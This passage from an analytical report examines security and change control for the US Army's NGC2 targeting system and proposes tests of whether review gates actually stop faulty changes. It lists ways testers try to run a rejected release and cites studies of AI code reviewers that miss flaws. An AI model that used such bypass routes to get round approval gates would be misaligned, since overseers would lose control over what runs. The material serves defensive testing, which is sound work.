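Gabriele Chiulli, however, wrote on 5 September that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". He was then the Army's chief technology officer and, as the prototype's authorizing official, was responsible for its security. Both ratings could be correct, since a system that is easy to build can also be easy to break into.

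BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report, gives the main findings. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties, and the system did not log what users did. It also hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity code vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that an intruder could probably gain lasting, undetected access.

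Some of the 600 or more vulnerabilities in those three applications may have been harmless, because scanners often flag code that an attacker could not exploit. Even so, sorting through 600 at 15 minutes each would take one person 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

Pomerleau first reported the story in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, published by Breaking Defense on 1 October. The article quotes Chiulli's complaint of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process". This complaint is more serious than a list of flaws, because a team can fix every flaw on the list and still let in new ones the following week.

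In the hypothetical mission, these faults could have let a supply clerk read the division's target list. If the system also let the clerk edit the list, the clerk could have changed a target's location without leaving a record. None of the reported findings concerned whether the software gave correct target locations.

Ten days after Chiulli signed the memo, the 4th Infantry Division fired a howitzer with NGC2's beta artillery software. The division was also extending the system to brigades in Korea, in the Middle East and on the US southern border, which had begun to receive equipment and logins, according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (2025), which drew on a visit in mid-September. If the access fault was still there, each new login could have given its user access to far more data than they needed.

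### The replies and what the memo shows

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it does not address the missing activity log or the flaws in other companies' applications.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior at the time, said the assessment had helped the Army sort and reduce the vulnerabilities. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'*, a summary of the coverage, reports that he said most of the problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work. The Army might have finished those fixes before it fired the howitzer if they took days, but if they took weeks, some of the problems were still in place when it fired.

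The memo is good evidence that a review at this approval gate could find serious faults. An official outside the companies examined the system about two months after the contract award and bluntly described its weaknesses before the first big exercise. The replies suggest that his findings led to repairs.

It is much weaker evidence that the gate could stop anything. The division held the live firing earlier than planned, and press accounts of the memo mention no order to wait. Chiulli may have allowed the exercise under conditions that made the risk acceptable, such as a closed network with few users. That would have been sensible, but the public cannot check whether he did.

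The evidence for the repairs comes from Anduril and Army officials. Garciga's account deserves more weight than Anduril's because his own office had found the faults, but he had an interest in reassuring people about an Army priority. A second assessment using the same tests would have shown whether the faults were fixed, but the Army is not known to have published one. The public learned of the first assessment only through a leak, so the lack of later memos in the press doesn't show that later assessments found no faults.

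### From one howitzer to a whole division

The 4th Infantry Division planned to add new functions about every six weeks in exercises called Ivy Sting, followed by a division-wide exercise called Ivy Mass, though GAO lists the Ivy Stings as monthly. The 25th Infantry Division tried Lockheed Martin's version of the system in a parallel series called Lightning Surge. The table combines Army, GAO and press accounts.

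| Exercise | Date | Software added or tried | Live fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting 1 | September 2025 | Beta artillery software | Yes |
| Ivy Sting 2 | November 2025 | Airspace and headquarters tools (planned) | Not reported |
| Ivy Sting 3 | By mid-December 2025 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ivy Sting 4 | January–February 2026 | AI applications, data sharing with allies | Yes |
| Ivy Sting 5 | By March 2026 (planned) | Division command structure | Not reported |
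| Lightning Surge 2 | February 2026 | Digital artillery missions | Not reported |
| Ivy Mass | May 2026 | All four layers across a division | Yes |
| Lightning Surge 3 | May 2026 | Sensor, artillery and airspace data in one platform | Not reported |

Live-fire exercises did not always test the targeting software. A photo caption in the U.S. Army's *4th Infantry Division showcases Ivy Sting 4* describes cavalry soldiers in a live-fire exercise but does not mention whether NGC2 supplied their targets. At Ivy Mass, a fire support officer used NGC2 to send missions to the guns and track them to completion, according to the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*. The division also had to keep operating during cyber and electronic attacks modelled on real threats, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

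Accounts of Ivy Sting 1 differ, possibly because they cover different days. Breaking Defense reported that the division hit one target with the new artillery software and one with the old. Anduril, in an account that Soldier Systems republished, mentioned 26 live missions and claimed that the exercise proved that NGC2 "works under operational conditions". The software did not have to choose between weapons, because the exercise did not include several units that could engage the same target. Even if the 26 missions were independent and none failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be nearly 11%, by the method in the previous section.

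Between the larger additions, engineers also fixed individual problems. Soldiers were getting some fixes overnight instead of after six months, according to 1001rss' *The US Army says it's now getting soldiers next-day fixes*, a repost of a Business Insider article. This helps a soldier whose map keeps freezing, but it also requires someone to write, check and install a change in one night, possibly while the division is still using the old version.

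### Who approved the changes, and who wrote them

Public accounts of the exercises don't identify who approved any particular release, but several people had some authority. The Army's programme managers each ran one layer, and Chiulli judged security. Inside the 4th Infantry Division, a new office called the C2 Support Element took charge of the data and application layers and of integrating the parts, while the division's signal staff kept the transport layer.

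This division of work is sensible, but some faults cross the boundaries. For example, a slow radio link could delay a detection by a minute, and the application could then treat one moving truck as two. The signal staff would see a working link, and the application's developers would see code that behaved as they intended. The C2 Support Element would be the most likely to notice, since it connected the layers, but it also had to get the next exercise running within weeks.

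Company engineers worked in a lab at Fort Carson, the division's base, alongside the Army's buyers and the people who write its requirements and doctrine. Tom Keane, an engineering executive at Anduril, described this to Breaking Defense as "co-engineering with the customer". Working together should help engineers learn quickly what soldiers need, but people who helped design a function may find it harder to reject.

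Checks on new applications seem to have become stricter over the ten months. In July 2026 Joe Welch, the Army official in charge of buying command-and-control systems, told Axios that every application undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment. If that is right, the Army had by then closed the gap that let unassessed applications onto the platform in 2025. Army Cyber Command, which is outside the programme, also assessed NGC2's cyber defences during the year, but not the accuracy of targeting. It passed its findings to the developers and has not published them.

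NGC2's AI models could change too. Major General Patrick Ellis, commander of the 4th Infantry Division, told Breaking Defense that he wanted to train models, including some that help recognise targets, on data from his brigade at the southern border. Such data might contain many civilian trucks and few rocket launchers, so it could help a model recognise a crane truck but would be of little help with launchers. Ellis did not explain who would test or approve a retrained model.

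Army announcements and press coverage of these exercises describe AI as part of NGC2 but do not mention AI tools writing any of its code. More than 60 companies were involved, so some of their developers probably used such tools. The exercises show that the Army and its suppliers changed the software quickly, but without a record of which changes AI wrote, they cannot show whether review kept up with AI-written code.

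Public accounts of Anduril's award also do not identify the budget activity that funded the prototype. Instruction 8430.01 excludes software developed with early-stage research money until it enters acquisition or operational use. The instruction took effect about six weeks after the prototype phase ended, so the funding category matters mainly for later changes. Keane said that Anduril was treating the software as a production system whatever the contract called it, and it would be odd for the Army to apply a looser standard.

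### Ten days at Fort Irwin

The prototype phase ended with Project Convergence Capstone 6, held from 20 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that about 10,000 soldiers from the 4th Infantry Division took part, but Terrill's figure of 10,000 also includes allied forces and company staff, so the division's share may have been smaller. Participants tried more than 90 technologies.

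The 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment played the enemy. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how a team of more than 100 added simulated units to both sides. The simulated units' messages loaded the network with the traffic of a much larger force, and the team could increase that traffic as needed. The simulation was less advanced at modeling jamming and broken connections, and the officer in charge hoped to have a better model of them by the next experiment.

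Soldiers in the mock battle fired blanks, but the exercise may have been at least as good a test of targeting software as a live shot on a range, because the opposing force moved and tried to win. If the assessors recorded the actual positions of the opposing force's vehicles, they could compare them with the positions on commanders' screens and count the errors. The Army has not published such a comparison.

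Ellis was happiest with the shared map. He told reporters that it showed soldiers' locations and where "we perceived the enemy to be", which let the division fire and move faster (Axios, *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert*, 2026). "Perceived" is accurate because the map can be wrong, and an error would mislead everyone using it at once.

Other parts worked less well. Soldiers told DefenseScoop that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. They also said that some applications did not display all the data they needed. Axios reported that some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform, and that others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets.

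A whiteboard is slow to update, but soldiers can check the software against it. A soldier who has drawn two trucks on it may ask why the screen shows one. The whiteboard also works when the network is down. If a tablet loses its connection and keeps showing old positions, its user could aim at a place the enemy left ten minutes ago, even if nobody has changed the software.

Commanders had already secured a simpler login for the tablets. An earlier version made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing gloves in moving vehicles. The suppliers redesigned it so that soldiers log in once and other security checks run in the background. This probably made soldiers more willing to use the tablets. But if they pass a tablet around after one of them has logged in, the audit log won't show who did what, which is also the problem with shared accounts.

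### A quarantined application

The most direct evidence of a working control comes from Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel of the division's C2 Support Element. He told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it from the rest of the system while investigators looked for signs of an intrusion. Axios does not give the date, so this may have happened at Capstone 6 or shortly before it.

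In September 2025 Chiulli warned that an intruder could remain on the platform undetected. By summer 2026, the platform had tools that could detect unusual behaviour and respond by changing what was running, without waiting for a person.

Neither the Army nor Axios has reported what the investigators concluded. They may have found an attack, a harmless update that looked suspicious, or a fault in the monitoring tools. If it was a false alarm, soldiers lost access to an application unnecessarily, and frequent false alarms could tempt a unit to switch the tools off. The public account also omits the application's name and purpose, how long it was unavailable, and whether soldiers needed it.

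Isolating an application can create a new danger, depending on what the application does. If the quarantined application supplied the no-strike list, the commander's card could show no protected site near the barn simply because the list was missing. The card would need to show that the list was unavailable. If the application had already been giving wrong positions, someone would also have to recheck every target it had been used for.

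### The decision to scale

On 29 July, the last day of Capstone 6, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force. In the announcement, which the military's media service DVIDS carried, Ellis called NGC2 "functional but not optimized" and said his division would spend the next year refining how it fights with the system. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk was moving too slowly.

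Ellis's phrase "not optimized" is candid, but it doesn't set a standard. It could refer to an awkward menu or to targets that sometimes appear in the wrong place. The Army did not commit to every part of the prototype. General Christopher LaNeve said it would abandon equipment that had not performed as claimed, and Welch said that redundant applications or poor hardware might not go to other units. Officials did not name the parts they might drop.

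The timing suggests that the decision did not depend on a full analysis of the exercise. More than 100 assessors had collected data, which then went to another team for analysis. An early announcement was not necessarily reckless, because the Army already had results from earlier exercises and could still change its plans. But if the analysis later revealed a serious targeting error, officials would have to slow a rollout they had already announced.

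The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote detailed reports on several NGC2 exercises, and GAO summarises one about an Ivy Sting exercise held in January and February 2026. The testers found progress in all four layers of the system, including the AI applications and data sharing with allies. They judged the transport layer resilient and effective but noted that the exercise had not fully stressed it. They left a review of the system's vulnerabilities, and tests of the data layer with poor connections, to later events.

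This is the closest thing to an independent finding, and it is broadly favourable. But only GAO's summary is public, and it gives no error rate for targets. The fiscal 2025 report by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has no separate NGC2 entry, but the next report will cover the period of Capstone 6.

### Fielding since July

In September, III Armored Corps in Texas began to receive the transport and infrastructure layers. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that I Corps, headquartered in Washington state, would get the full stack, starting with software in October. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO criticised the Army for lacking a detailed schedule and an estimate of total costs. The Department of War has since told GAO that the Army has a schedule to 2032 and is checking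 a cost estimate, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army's Battlefield Network Modernization Effort* (Edwards, 2026).

All these units are due to share one data layer. In June the Army chose Anduril to lead it, with Palantir and the data company Raft as partners. Lockheed Martin will help the 25th Infantry Division adopt Anduril's version. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reported that Anduril hoped to finish that work by the end of 2026. With one data layer, the Army can fix a fault once for all units, but a bad change could also reach them all, and the Army will no longer have a second version to compare it with.

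Ceder (2026), in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, reported on 14 October that nine companies would share $93.6 million over one year to build more applications. Chiulli's memo listed applications from outside suppliers among the main weaknesses, and reviewers will have more of them to check as more units come to depend on the results.

Anduril also received a contract worth up to $1.8 billion in October to keep developing the data layer. How fast the Army can field NGC2 now depends partly on money. It has asked for nearly $4 billion for the system in fiscal 2027, including $904 million for research and development. I Corps wants NGC2 across its formation by the end of that fiscal year, but its commander, Lieutenant General Matt McFarlane, said on 13 October that this depended on resources outside his control. As of 21 October, the Senate had not passed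 the annual defence bill and Congress was in recess, according to Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*.

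## Evidence that separates robust control from nominal control

As NGC2 spreads to more divisions, its programme offices will accumulate thousands of records of approved changes. Those records can't show whether the approvals did any good, because the number of changes reviewers reject depends on both how many faulty ones they receive and how carefully they check.

### Two gates that approve 98% of changes

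Suppose Gate A and Gate B each review 1,000 changes and approve 980. Gate A receives 20 faulty changes and rejects all of them. Gate B receives 100 faulty changes and rejects 20 changes at random, of which about two are faulty. Both gates have the same approval rate, but Gate A lets through no faulty changes and Gate B lets through about 98. Gate B also rejects about 18 sound changes, some of which may be repairs that units need.

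Nobody could tell a robust gate from a nominal one using the totals alone. They would also have to know which changes were faulty, and a programme needs gates because it doesn't know that in advance.

Written procedures are no better as evidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a technical monograph, cites Ben Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government policies on human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight the policies assigned to them. A rising approval rate is ambiguous too, since the code may have improved or the reviewers may be busier.

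Tests that a nominal control would fail provide better evidence, as long as the testers decide beforehand what counts as failure. Six such tests would cover most of the control system.

### Planted faults in code and targets

A seeded fault is a known defect that testers plant to see whether a control catches it. Testers from outside the programme could write 40 faulty changes and submit them through ordinary developer accounts over ten weeks, mixed in with real work. One might widen the merging distance to 100 metres, and another might shorten the instructions to the model that summarises targets. At an hour per review, the faulty changes would take four hours a week, a tenth of the review team's available time in the earlier example.

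The measure is the share of seeded faults that reviewers stop before release. Gate A should stop nearly all of them. Gate B, which rejects 2% of everything at random, would probably stop one or none. For faults that move a target, a programme might set the pass mark at 36 out of 40.

Testers should count a reviewer's decisions to accept or reject changes, not its comments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong code. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, including 16 whose defects it had named in its reviews. A review log can therefore contain many perceptive comments even when the reviewer blocked few wrong changes.

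The trial also needs fault-free changes for comparison, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded fault. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a small audit of this kind. An AI auditor examined 12 programming tasks, each in a clean and a faulty version. It found 10 of the 12 defects and accepted all 12 clean versions. With so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

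Testers can also plant bad targets in an exercise without live ammunition. They might feed in recorded video of a crane truck labelled as a rocket launcher and note whether the analyst, the legal adviser or the commander stops the strike. The strike cell fails if a simulated fire order goes out. Testers could then load the code faults that reviewers missed into a training copy of the system to see whether the strike cell notices the bad targets those faults produce.

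### A refusal that reaches the unit

A rejection is useful only if it keeps the release off the unit's computers. To check this, testers submit a harmless release with a known hash and have the reviewer reject it. They then try to get it running anyway, for example by installing it directly, reusing an old approval, resubmitting it as a prototype or waiting for the request to time out. They count the routes that work, and the control fails the test if there are any.

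Testers should also try to break the gate. Jarmak recommends disabling each component that a gate depends on and checking that a rejection still blocks every path. Some gates "fail open", meaning that they let changes through when a part is missing. This happened with two of her own gates. Scripts could bypass her approval queue when components were absent. Another gate was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the failure, but it stopped working when one program was missing. Two gates built by one engineer don't show how often this happens, but both would have looked sound on a diagram of the process.

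Evidence from past rejections is easier to gather. A programme can list every release its officials rejected in the last six months and search unit computers for their hashes. If officials rejected nothing in that time, the programme has to stage a rejection.

### Rollback in a unit without a network

In this test, an exercise director cuts a brigade command post off from the network and tells its staff by voice radio that the current release misplaces targets. The staff have to restore the earlier release, with its matching model, instructions and settings, and check the hash on every computer. The clock stops when the last computer is running the earlier release and the staff have rechecked every waiting target the faulty release proposed.

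The time limit for rollback should depend on how quickly the command post handles targets. If it handles 12 an hour and the staff keep working during a 90-minute rollback, 18 targets pass through the faulty release. A programme willing to accept three would need a limit of 15 minutes, or an order to stop using the software until rollback is complete.

The unit fails if it exceeds the limit or needs a download or a company engineer. It also fails if it leaves some computers on the faulty release, because one screen could show two trucks where another shows one. Testers should reconnect the network before they finish, to check whether an automatic update reinstalls the faulty release.

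Civilian network operators face a similar problem as AI agents begin to change their systems. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on such agents in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They found fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence about those that change configurations. They propose setting rollback duties for each level of authority an agent receives.

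### A mission rebuilt from its logs

After an exercise, testers pick a mission at random and give its logs to investigators from another organisation. Because the testers choose afterwards, the unit cannot keep unusually good records for that one mission. Without interviewing anyone, the investigators must identify the release, model, configuration and data versions, describe what the commander saw, and explain why the software put the target where it did. Observers who filmed the screens and recorded the vehicles' positions have the correct answers.

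Testers count the right answers, wrong answers and blanks, and record how many hours the work took. A wrong answer is worse than a blank because it could lead an inquiry to blame the wrong person, so a reasonable standard would permit a few blanks but no wrong answers.

Testers can make the test harder by having an administrator change the display threshold through an unlogged route, since a hash chain would not reveal the change.

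### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first decision

Testers remove the names, comments and decisions from a random sample of approved changes, then count the serious faults a second reviewer finds in them. A programme might treat more than one serious fault in a sample of 50 as a failure. For targets, the second reviewer would be an analyst who watches the original video without the software's label.

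This test uses real faults, and the overlap between two reviewers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults in a batch of changes, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, so the second reviewer's 10 are presumably about half of all the faults, which puts the total near 20. Together they found 16, so both missed about four.

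That estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If neither reviewer knows how closely trucks park, both will miss the 100-metre rule and the estimate will be too low. High agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are finding the faults either, because, as Jarmak points out, two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time.

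An AI reviewer could supply the second opinion cheaply, but it would review some kinds of change less well than others. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files for AI agents. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. When the researchers gave three AI reviewers the changes that people had reviewed, along with the full code repositories, the AI reviewers reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 human concerns.

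The scoring was strict, and an AI reviewer may have raised other valid points. But people were much more likely to comment on what was missing from a file, and the invented edit caused this kind of fault by removing doubts from the commander's card. A person should therefore do the second review when a change affects a model's instructions. The case for AI review is stronger for ordinary code, because the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested found many bugs that people had missed.

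### Thirty faults caught out of 40

The sixth test repeats the other five as the release rate rises. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded faults at the current rate, or 75%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With n faults and a proportion p caught, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 30 out of 40, the interval runs from about 60% to 86%. This rules out a gate like Gate B, and it also rules out reviewers who catch nine faults in ten.

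The programme then doubles the release rate, gives the same reviewers the same weekly hours, and plants 40 new faults. The table shows three possible results. The last column uses Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of the two runs.

| Caught in the second run | Rate | Plausible change from the first run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 75% | From 19 points worse to 19 points better |
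| 24 of 40 | 60% | From 34 points worse to 5 points better |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | From 43 points worse to 4 points worse |

Only the last result shows that reviewers did worse. By this method, the programme could rule out chance only if they caught 21 or fewer. Catching 30 again would be encouraging, but it would not show that review had kept up, because the true rate could still have fallen by as much as 19 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 75% to 60%, the programme would need about 150 seeded faults in each run. At an hour per fault, one run would take the whole team almost four weeks, so a small programme would have to spread it over a year or pool its results with other programmes.

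Even a clear fall would not prove that the higher rate caused it, since the new faults might have been harder to find. Testers can reduce this problem by preparing two sets of faults and having half the reviewers see each set at the higher rate. The trial should also last long enough for reviewers to tire, because a team can get through one busy week by working harder.

Showing the same few faults to more people adds less information than the number of reviews suggests. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, ran several AI review set-ups three times each on the same eight cases. A set-up with two blind passes found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. If the runs were all independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time. After correcting for the repeated cases, Kwon put the figure at 6.25%, above the usual 5% cut-off.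 Likewise, five reviewers examining the same eight faults do not provide 40 independent trials.

The number of missed faults can rise even when the catch rate or the revert rate stays flat. If the volume doubles and the catch rate falls from 75% to 60%, the number of missed faults more than triples, so a programme should set a limit on that number as well as on the rate.

### Results from code review, airports and nuclear plants

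Software researchers have run seeded-fault trials with human reviewers. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 developers do 72 reviews. The earlier finding that AI comments steer reviewers' attention comes from this experiment. The researchers based their issues on a catalogue of problems that reviewers find in practice, and left out very obvious ones such as crashes.

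Developers who worked alone found a median of half the planted issues. Those who started with a ChatGPT review also found a median of half, but that review already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers added few others. Their reports listed more problems overall, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7. A manager who counted comments would have concluded that the AI had improved the reviews, even though the median share of planted issues found was the same.

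That trial used GPT-4, so its rates are weak evidence about current tools. The method still applies. Tufano and colleagues also support showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they submit their own.

Covert tests of airport security are closer to a test of a whole kill chain. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had got past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Seventy tests is a small sample, but the result was so extreme that the true detection rate was very unlikely to be above 12%. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that the tests covered the whole checkpoint in real conditions, and he listed failures of technology, procedure and people.

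The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, got better results when it tested itself. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that screeners did worse when outside contractors took over the tests at 40 airports. GAO reported in 2016 that the agency's earlier pass rates had probably been too high. A programme office that planted faults in its own software to test its reviewers could overrate them in the same way.

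The TSA did not always fix the weaknesses that tests revealed. In 2016 the agency neither required airports to act on national recommendations from the tests nor tracked whether they did. It later set up a process to address vulnerabilities, but GAO found that officials sometimes took up to seven months to assign an office to begin work on one. By June 2019 the process had not resolved any of the vulnerabilities (GAO 2019). A test of software control should therefore include a deadline for repairs and a retest with different faults of the same kind.

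The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock attacks on nuclear plants, known as force-on-force exercises. The NRC reported that it ran 33 in 2025 and rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. It also reported that these exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are hard to spot in security plans and other documents. For example, NRC inspectors advised guards on how to avoid shooting each other. Testing a rollback plan is likely to reveal weaknesses that are just as hard to spot in the written version.

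The closest military example is Army Cyber Command's assessment of NGC2's defences. Its results are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how many weaknesses the assessors found or whether the developers fixed them.

Independent testers, realistic conditions and tracked repairs would all suit tests of software control. These tests would have to be more frequent than those at airport checkpoints, because a checkpoint changes slowly while a targeting system may have a new release next week. The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) urged the Pentagon to test continuously, including during training and operations. Ordinary exercises would therefore be the natural place for these tests. But GAO notes that in November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to reduce test oversight. It is therefore unclear who would have the staff and authority to run them.

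### Objections to testing people with planted faults

People who know they are being tested will probably try harder. TSA screeners could recognise the testers, and officials at seven of ten airports told GAO that they struggled to find anonymous ones. Code reviewers see an account name instead of a face, so testers can hide among real developers for months. Reviewers should know that seeded faults exist but not when to expect them. If that keeps them alert all year, the programme benefits. Target approval is harder to test fairly, because everyone involved knows when it is an exercise. Good results there would be weak evidence of how a tired crew would perform in a war, though bad results would still be worrying.

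Once a catch rate affects budgets or promotions, people will also try to raise the rate itself. Reviewers may learn which faults testers like to plant and neglect the rest. Testers can vary the faults and keep individual scores out of personnel files, and the sound changes in the trial will expose reviewers who reject too much. The choice of faults also needs protection from conflicts of interest. NRC staff have proposed an option to give plant operators a larger role in writing mock attack scenarios. Operators know their plants' weak points, but they also have a reason to avoid testing them. A contractor that planted faults in its own code would have the same conflict.

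Seeded faults may be easier to find than real ones. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, an AI reviewer caught five textbook errors, such as mishandled leap years, in every run, but its results varied widely when the faults required specialist knowledge. Because a trial built from textbook errors would make almost any reviewer look good, testers can instead reinsert faults that the programme discovered late into the current code. They can also check the seeded result against blind second review. If reviewers catch 75% of seeded faults but the second reviewer finds that they miss half the real ones, the seeded faults are too easy to find.

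The most serious objection to seeding faulty changes is that one could escape the test and misdirect a real weapon. Two people outside the programme should keep the list of seeded changes, and testers should withdraw each one as soon as reviewers have decided on it. The pipeline should build seeded changes only into an isolated copy of the system. Jarmak warns that a test becomes an incident if it lets a failed gate alter a live system. These precautions lower the risk but cannot remove it, so a unit at war should test with recorded missions on separate equipment.

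Finally, officials may classify the results. Secrecy can stop an enemy from exploiting a detailed list of what reviewers miss, but it can also keep findings from the people who have to act on them. CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, published in March 2026, describes how the Department of Homeland Security restricted one finding from covert airport tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Almost five months after the inspector general issued the report, the TSA had not sent the formal response required within 90 days.

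### What a programme could publish

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers a workable model. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* (2025) says that the law requires an unclassified account of the inspection results every year, with a classified version if needed. The public learns how many exercises succeeded, while the details stay in a restricted annex. According to NRC figures, 33 of 35 exercises were effective in 2023, close to the 2025 result. With so few exercises, the difference between the two years is not meaningful, but a reader could notice if the count fell to 20.

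By contrast, the unclassified summary of DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) confirms that weaknesses exist but gives no test results, so readers cannot tell how often screeners missed items.

A software programme could safely publish the number of seeded faults and the share that reviewers caught, grouped into broad types such as position errors and access errors. It could also publish the release rate during the trial, whether units met the rollback limit, how many questions the outside investigators answered correctly, and how many earlier findings remained open. It should withhold descriptions of the faults, the names of units and the methods testers used to bypass a gate. It could also delay publication until the tested release was out of service, which would be a short wait for software that changes every few weeks.

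Results can be published only if someone keeps running the tests. The NRC has voted to phase out the mock attacks it leads at operating reactors, according to Oil & Gas 360. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, condemns the agency's cuts to security oversight. If plant operators take over the exercises, the published success rate could rise without any improvement in security, much as the TSA's own tests produced better scores than its contractors' tests did.

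### NGC2 and the six tests

The table compares the six tests with the public record of NGC2 from September 2025 to October 2026. "Unknown" means the public accounts discussed in the previous section report no result. The Army may have run some of these tests without announcing them. The rejection test counts as partly met because monitoring tools isolated an application and so changed what was running, but that is not the same as keeping a rejected release away from units.

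| Test | Public evidence on NGC2 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults in code and target proposals | No reported trial. The Army could have compared commanders' screens with the opposing force's real positions at Fort Irwin, but has published no comparison. | Unknown |
| Rejection that stops a release | A security official found serious faults in September 2025, but press accounts mention no order to delay the live firing. In 2026, tools automatically quarantined an application. | Partly met |
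| Timed rollback in a disconnected unit | Soldiers received some fixes overnight and sometimes lost their connections. No account gives the time needed to return to an earlier release. | Unknown |
| Reconstruction of a mission by outsiders | The first prototype did not log what users did. No later account describes a reconstruction. | Not met in September 2025, unknown since |
| Blind second review | Army Cyber Command and Army testers examined parts of the system. No account describes a reviewer who worked without knowing an earlier decision. | Unknown |
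| Same tests at a higher release rate | The exercises grew from one howitzer to a whole division. No account compares the performance of a control at different release rates. | Unknown |
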